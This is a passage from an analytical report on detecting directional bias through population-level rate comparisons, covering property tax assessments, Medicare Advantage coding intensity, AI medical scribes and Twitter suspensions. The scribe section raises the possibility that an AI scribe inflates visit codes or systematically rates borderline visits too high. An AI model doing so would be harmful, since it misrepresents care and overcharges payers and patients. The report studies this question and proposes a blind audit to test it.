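The 2013 IAAO rules warn against comparing the ratios of cheap and expensive groups for a related reason, a "boundary effect" that is strongest in the highest and lowest groups. This effect could distort Berry's comparison of the top and bottom tenths. Suppose that home values in a county are log-normally distributed, with about two thirds between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median, and that noise scatters sale prices around true values by about 15%. Even with perfect assessments, the bottom tenth by price would then have ratios about 16% higher than the top tenth. For noise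 alone to produce a twofold gap, prices would have to scatter by about 35%, which would push the COD to around 28. Prices of ordinary houses are unlikely to be that noisy, so noise probably explains part of the gap that Berry found, but not most of it.

Noise affects the PRD less. If prices scatter around true values by a fraction v, the PRD rises to roughly 1 + v² even when assessments are perfect. When v is 10%, this adds only 0.01. The accepted range extends further above 1.00 than below it to allow for this upward bias. When v is 25%, which is more typical of vacant land, the PRD would reach 1.06, outside the accepted range.

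This rule can be used to check Idaho's figures for vacant residential land, because the total scatter in the ratios sets an upper limit on the scatter in prices. Statewide, the ratios vary by 27%, so noise could produce a PRD as high as 1.08, and the actual PRD is 1.04. Noise could explain the high PRDs in about a dozen of the 21 counties above the accepted range. In Twin Falls County, however, 141 sales gave a PRD of 1.10, and noise could explain at most about 1.07. The evidence that Idaho assesses vacant land regressively is therefore weaker than the failure rate suggests, but some remains.

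Sorting homes by assessed value instead of price would create the opposite false pattern, because homes that the assessor overvalued by mistake would land in the expensive group. PRB uses the average of the two, so the false patterns offset each other, but fully only when prices and assessments are about equally noisy.

A May 2026 draft of the IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) makes a new Vertical Equity Indicator the main test of directional bias. The median ratios of the lowest-valued and highest-valued groups must be within 10% of each other, after adjustment for the overall median, and a jurisdiction fails only if the excess is statistically significant. The PRD alone may not be enough to detect this bias. In the draft's worked example of 54 sales, the PRD is 0.993, well within the accepted range, but the PRB is +0.19, meaning that ratios rise by 19% each time value doubles, and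 the new indicator is 49%.

Some respondents objected that the new indicator was too dominant in an earlier draft, according to the IAAO's (2026) summary of the changes. The IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a consensus in July that the indicator should be the preferred measure but that assessors may use others. A third draft was still to come.

The independent appraisals that the draft suggests where sales are scarce could also separate unlucky sales from hidden defects, which a better statistic still can't do. If appraisers who don't know the sale prices inspect the fifty cheaper houses and value them at about $300,000, the low prices were bad luck. If they find the damp and value the houses at $270,000, the assessments were too high.

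## Comparing billing and enforcement rates across whole populations

A diagnosis code or an account suspension usually can't be checked against a later event, the way a loan approval can be checked against a default or a home valuation against a sale price. Auditors who can't re-check individual decisions can still compare rates, such as diagnoses per patient or suspensions per thousand accounts, with those in a similar population or in the same population at an earlier date. This comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular decision was right.

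The gap between the two rates has two parts:

observed gap = lean between the populations + difference in their correct rates

A comparison of billing or enforcement rates across whole populations can cover millions of cases, so sampling error almost disappears. The gap between the rates can reveal a bias that a system shares with its reviewers. But the gap also includes any difference in the populations' correct rates, the rates they would have if every decision were right. If one population has sicker patients or more rule-breakers, its correct rate will be different, and collecting more data won't remove that difference.

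### How MedPAC measures coding intensity

The most developed example concerns the diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers report. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), published in March, compares what Medicare pays for these insurers' members with what it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. One component is coding intensity, which MedPAC estimates as a ratio of two ratios:

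1 + coding intensity = (MA diagnosis score / traditional diagnosis score) / (MA demographic score / traditional demographic score)

MA stands for Medicare Advantage, and each score is a national average. The diagnosis score is the risk score used to set payments, and it rises when insurers code diagnoses more fully as well as when patients are sicker. The demographic score predicts spending from age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (insurance for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution, and an insurer's coding can't change any of these.

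In 2024 the average diagnosis score was 1.186 in Medicare Advantage and 1.028 in traditional Medicare, while the demographic scores were almost identical, at 1.004 and 1.005. Dividing the ratio of the diagnosis scores by the ratio of the demographic scores gives a coding intensity of 15.4%. New members have no diagnoses on file, so MedPAC assigns them a coding intensity of zero, which lowers the average to 14.7%. The law requires CMS to cut all Medicare Advantage scores by 5.9%, which leaves 7.9% uncorrected (1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079).

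| Payment year | Coding intensity | Left after the 5.9% cut | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% | 10% | $33 billion |
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | 8% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 12% | 6% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | 4% | $22 billion |

Most of the fall comes from a new payment formula, V28, which CMS phased in by thirds from 2024 to 2026. It removes or limits diagnoses that insurers recorded much more often than doctors in traditional Medicare did. On 2024 data, coding intensity would have been about 18% under the old formula and 9% under V28. The fall is therefore due more to changes in which codes Medicare pays for than to changes in how insurers record illness.

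The projections could still be well off. MedPAC lowered its estimate for 2025 from 16.4% to 12.5% within a year, as Hammond, Johnson and colleagues (2026) show in *The Medicare Advantage program*, a staff presentation to the commission. Of the 3.9-point drop, 1.8 points came from the first real V28 scores, 1.8 from slower growth in coding, and 0.3 from a technical change. Correa and Patil point out in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that uncorrected coding was also about 4% in 2019, after the 5.9% cut had taken full effect, and then grew to 10% as insurers adapted.

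A uniform cut also leaves large differences between insurers. Among the ten largest in 2024, coding ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. After the cut, the lowest-coding insurer's scores would be about 13% too low by traditional Medicare's standard, and the highest-coding insurer's about 13% too high. Raising the cut until the average reached zero would push the lowest-coding insurer's scores even further below that standard. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (Kronick, Chua and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one company, UnitedHealth, received 42% of the extra payments for 2021. The paper's total for that year, $33 billion, is well above MedPAC's $21 billion, which gives some idea of how much the choice of method matters.

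### Separating coding from the enrolment of cheaper patients

Insurers also gain when their members cost less than their risk scores predict, even if nobody adds a diagnosis. Two people may have the same illnesses on file, though one rarely sees a doctor. If such people are more likely to join Medicare Advantage, Medicare overpays insurers for their members. MedPAC calls this favourable selection.

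To measure it, MedPAC looks mainly at people who switched from traditional Medicare and compares their spending before the switch with what their scores predicted. Both figures come from traditional Medicare, so the insurers' coding can't affect them. MedPAC then uses traditional Medicare patients to estimate how the gap changes after people switch, and extends the result to members who never switched. These last two steps are less certain than the initial comparison.

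Suppose a man's score in traditional Medicare is 1.00, which predicts spending of $12,000, but he would cost $10,900. He joins a Medicare Advantage plan, and fuller coding raises his score to 1.10. After the 5.9% cut, Medicare pays about $12,420. Of the $1,520 excess, $1,100 comes from selection and $420 from coding.

The national figures have similar proportions. MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will pay insurers 14%, or $76 billion, more than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same members. Selection adds $57 billion and coding adds $22 billion, while other payment rules subtract about $3 billion. Only the $22 billion measures directional bias in how insurers record diagnoses. The $57 billion from selection arises because the payment formula overestimates what these members would cost, and it would remain even if insurers coded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does.

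### The insurers' objections and CMS's own estimate

Buck's *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, contrasts MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10% with CMS officials' estimate of 1.5% to 2%. Both estimates use the same ratio of ratios, but the officials used 2022 data to calculate what uncorrected coding would have been if the V28 formula had already applied. For the formula in force that year, CMS and MedPAC both arrive at 10%, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026).

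KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) explains that the CMS figure is also compatible with MedPAC's 4% for 2026, because coding intensity tends to grow. Over four years, MedPAC's recent trend of 0.7 points a year would add about 2.6 points after the cut, bringing the CMS range to 4.1–4.6%. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) adds that the officials' calculation assumes insurers don't change their behaviour. If insurers learn which V28 diagnoses pay best, the formula will save less than the calculation implies.

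Buck also cites an objection in a report by the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments in 2024 although the programme itself hadn't changed. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the overall total, but a weaker reason to doubt the coding estimate. MedPAC's previous method matched members by age, sex and length of enrolment. When MedPAC revised it to allow for more characteristics, it gave coding estimates for 2007 to 2021 similar to those from the new method.

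A more serious problem is that Medicare Advantage members might really be sicker than other people of the same age, sex and income. The method would count their extra illness as coding, a limitation that MedPAC (2026) acknowledges. Adding race to the demographic score raised the estimate of coding intensity by less than a point. But race and age are crude guides to health, so this test can't rule out a real difference in illness.

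Evidence from outside the billing system is more helpful. In a study cited by MedPAC, Oseran and colleagues used laboratory data and medical records to compare people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, adjusting for age and sex. Obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage, although diabetes was. Yet in the payment data, Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. In another study MedPAC cites, members' risk scores rose by 25% within two years of their doctor joining a corporate practice, but their use of care and the illness implied by their prescriptions did not rise. Sicker patients would normally use more care, so these results point to coding, though neither study provides a national total.

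Two other critiques deal mainly with selection. The analytics company Inovalon, with support from the insurers' trade association AHIP, compared 10,287 people who joined Medicare Advantage at 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. It concluded that Medicare Advantage insurers attract costlier patients. FTI Consulting, with support from AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, objected that MedPAC estimates selection without using insurers' records of care.

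In a reply from the USC Schaeffer Center, Lieberman and Ginsburg argue that Inovalon's sample leaves out disabled people and everyone who joined later, and that insurers' records are too incomplete to compare with traditional Medicare's claims. They have a stake in the argument too, because FTI also criticised their research and Ginsburg was a MedPAC commissioner until 2022. Their objection to the sample still holds, because 10,287 new retirees can't represent 35 million members.

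### Why record review and population comparison differ

For 2023, MedPAC's population comparison found about twice as much money as CMS's review of medical records.

| | Record review | Population comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Payment that the medical records support | Payment under traditional Medicare's coding habits |
| Result for 2023 | 4.94% net overpayment | About 10% uncorrected coding |
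| Amount | $19.2 billion | $38 billion |
| Percentage of | Medicare Advantage payments | What traditional Medicare would have spent |
| Main weakness | Sampling error and reviewers' mistakes | Unmeasured differences in health |

The percentages differ partly because their denominators differ. MedPAC's figures imply that traditional Medicare would have spent about $380 billion on these members, and that Medicare Advantage cost about $460 billion. MedPAC's $38 billion is 10% of the traditional Medicare amount but about 8% of the Medicare Advantage amount. CMS divides its $19.2 billion by payments of $389 billion.

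The larger reason is that a true diagnosis can raise a payment above what the patient would have cost. KFF gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom an insurer receives $10,943 a year. If the insurer searches his medical file and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the payment rises to $12,911. A record reviewer would find the diagnosis in the file and accept it. In traditional Medicare, his doctor might never have put it on a claim, because doctors there generally earn the same fee with or without it.

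Payments for such diagnoses are too high even when the disease costs money to treat. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in traditional Medicare have a condition that adds $4,000 a year to their costs, but doctors record it for only 60 of them. The 40 unrecorded patients raise the average cost of the 940 people without the code by about $170. A payment formula based on these data therefore adds $170 to everyone's payment and about $3,830 more for each person with the code. In traditional Medicare, these additions total $400,000, the actual cost of the condition.

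An insurer then enrols an identical group of 1,000 people and records the condition for all 100 who have it. The insurer receives about $553,000 under the formula for costs of $400,000. The extra $153,000 is payment for the 40 newly recorded patients, whose costs the formula had already spread across everyone. Every diagnosis is correct, so a record review finds no errors.

If an insurer and traditional Medicare report unsupported diagnoses at the same rate, a record review shows overpayments, but the population comparison shows no difference in coding.

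| Does the record support the diagnosis? | Would traditional Medicare have recorded it? | Record review | Population comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error | No excess |
| Yes | No | No error | Excess |
| No | Yes | Overpayment | No excess |
| No | No | Overpayment | Excess |

Both estimates include the diagnoses in the last row. MedPAC says the size of this overlap is unknown, so adding the $19.2 billion to the $38 billion would not give an accurate total.

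The second row seems to matter a great deal, given how insurers find diagnoses. MedPAC attributes about half of coding intensity in 2023, or $34 billion in payments before the 5.9% cut, to chart reviews and health risk assessments. Chart reviews search existing medical files for unreported conditions, and health risk assessments are questionnaires and check-ups that may lead to no treatment. MedPAC counted only diagnoses that appeared nowhere else in that year's records of care. A diagnosis taken from a medical file is likely to pass a check against that file, although some of these added diagnoses may be unsupported.

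From 2027, CMS will stop paying for diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a particular visit. CMS expects this to reduce payments by about 1.5%. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022. Insurers may also respond to the change by linking more reviews to visits.

The right measure of directional bias depends on the question. The record review has the right reference answer for whether insurers followed Medicare's documentation rules, while the population comparison has the right one for whether their coding raises Medicare's spending. Neither measures how far the recorded diagnoses depart from patients' true health.

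The two methods can also work together. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) proposes ranking insurers' contracts by coding intensity to help CMS decide which contracts' records to audit. Auditing high-ranking contracts could show how much of their excess coding lacks support in medical records, but not the error rate for the whole programme.

### AI note-taking and higher billing

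The same ambiguity arises when doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Some also suggest a billing code. If billing rises afterwards, the scribe may be recording work that doctors used to leave out, or it may be making ordinary visits look more complex than they were.

The strongest evidence so far comes from a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study of nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF reports that the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more relative value units per week than the others. Medicare uses these units to set fees, and at its 2025 rates the difference is worth about $3,044 a year per physician, which would come to about $300 million for 100,000 physicians.

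Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients. Billed work per visit therefore rose by about 2.9% (1.058 / 1.028), so roughly half the extra billing came from seeing more people. The other half could reflect more care in each visit, more complete coding or inflated coding. The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, says the study can't yet separate extra services from changes in coding. The physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and all worked in one health system.

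Insurers rejected the same proportion of claims from adopters and non-adopters. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, but it is weak evidence about whether the scribe biased billing in one direction. Insurers reviewing a claim generally check whether the note supports the billing code, and if a scribe exaggerated a visit, its note would usually support the higher code. Denial rates could therefore stay the same whether the scribe had corrected old omissions or inflated the bills.

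Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels of complexity rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

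This is weak evidence about scribes, because the analysis has no comparison group. Most adoption came towards the end of the period, and in 2021 new national rules changed how doctors choose these codes. In Trilliant's earlier research on physicians' offices generally, the share of visits billed at the second-highest level for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The measures aren't identical, but a national rise of 6.5 points suggests that much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without AI.

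### Corrected under-coding or inflation

Trilliant, a health data company, favours the innocent explanation that doctors used to bill too little, because their notes were incomplete or they feared fraud accusations, and that scribes follow fixed coding rules. It also thinks fraud is unlikely, since fraud on this scale would require vendors or unrelated hospitals to conspire. But if several hospitals use the same model and it rates borderline visits one level too high, that bias will make all their bills rise together without any conspiracy or intent.

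The American Hospital Association's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the rise to sicker patients and the new coding rules, and calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated. It notes that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate that index from the diagnoses and procedures they code, so fuller coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The association also points out that simpler care has moved out of hospitals. That could explain why the remaining inpatient cases are more complex, but the UCSF and Trilliant figures are for outpatient visits.

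Insurers base their case mainly on the bills that hospitals send them. Several have told investors that hospitals' coding is becoming more intense, and have implied that AI is responsible. Their claims data can show that billing rose, but not what happened in the consulting room. Insurers and hospitals each benefit financially if regulators accept their explanation. The UCSF study was funded more independently, by a gift from two private donors, although the university's own health system gains from the extra billing.

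The hospital association says that some insurers now reduce the level of a bill automatically, without reading the medical record, and often reverse these reductions on appeal. But hospitals are likely to appeal the cases they expect to win, so their successes don't show that the reductions set bills too low overall. An insurer that doesn't check the bills before reducing them can't rule out that bias either.

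Re-coding a random sample of visits blind could settle most of this dispute. Expert coders would listen to recordings of visits by doctors with and without scribes, and assign each visit a level without seeing the note, the billed code or whether the doctor used AI. The signed error is the billed level minus the coders' level. The table shows three possible results that would all raise billing by the same amount.

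| Average error without a scribe (levels per 100 visits) | Average error with a scribe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | The scribe corrected under-coding |
| 0 | +4 | The scribe inflated the codes |
| −2 | +2 | Half correction, half inflation |

Trilliant notes that scribes already create a digital record that auditors could use. Visits without a scribe have no such record, so researchers would have to record some of them for the study. Researchers could also assign scribes to doctors at random, so that differences between early adopters and other doctors don't bias the comparison. If doctors miscode one visit in five by a single level, detecting a difference of 3 levels per 100 visits would take about 3,500 visits in each group, which is feasible for a large health system.

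The coders must not work from the AI's notes, because a note that exaggerated the visit would bias their codes in the same direction as the scribe's. Ideally, the coders would not be employed by hospitals or insurers. Even a finding that scribes only corrected under-coding wouldn't settle what insurers should pay. If insurers and hospitals agreed on fees when doctors were under-coding, accurate codes would raise total spending for the same care, as in the Medicare Advantage example, and the two sides would have to negotiate new fees.

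### A gap in account suspensions

A study of content moderation found a much larger raw gap, but that gap reveals even less about directional bias. In *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those that had shared a pro-Biden one, a ratio of 4.4.

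Accounts on the pro-Trump side also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. To check whether this only reflected the raters' politics, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone, and the difference remained. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries, and concluded that even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would probably penalise conservatives more often.

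That doesn't prove Twitter was neutral. The researchers couldn't see why it suspended each account, and a platform could treat one side too harshly even if the two sides did behave differently. To test for this, an auditor would need to compare accounts that had broken the same rules equally often, or have reviewers judge a random sample of accounts from each side without knowing which side each account was on.

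The ratio alone is weak evidence of bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30% of accounts on one side and 5% on the other break the rules, and the platform suspends 40% of rule-breakers and 1% of everyone else, regardless of their politics. It would suspend 12.7% of the first group and about 3% of the second, a ratio of 4.3. It would also miss many more rule-breakers in the first group. Its lean, measured as wrongful suspensions minus misses, would be −17.3 points for the first group and about −2 points for the second. Judged by its own rules, the platform would be more lenient overall towards the first group, even though it suspended that group about four times as often.
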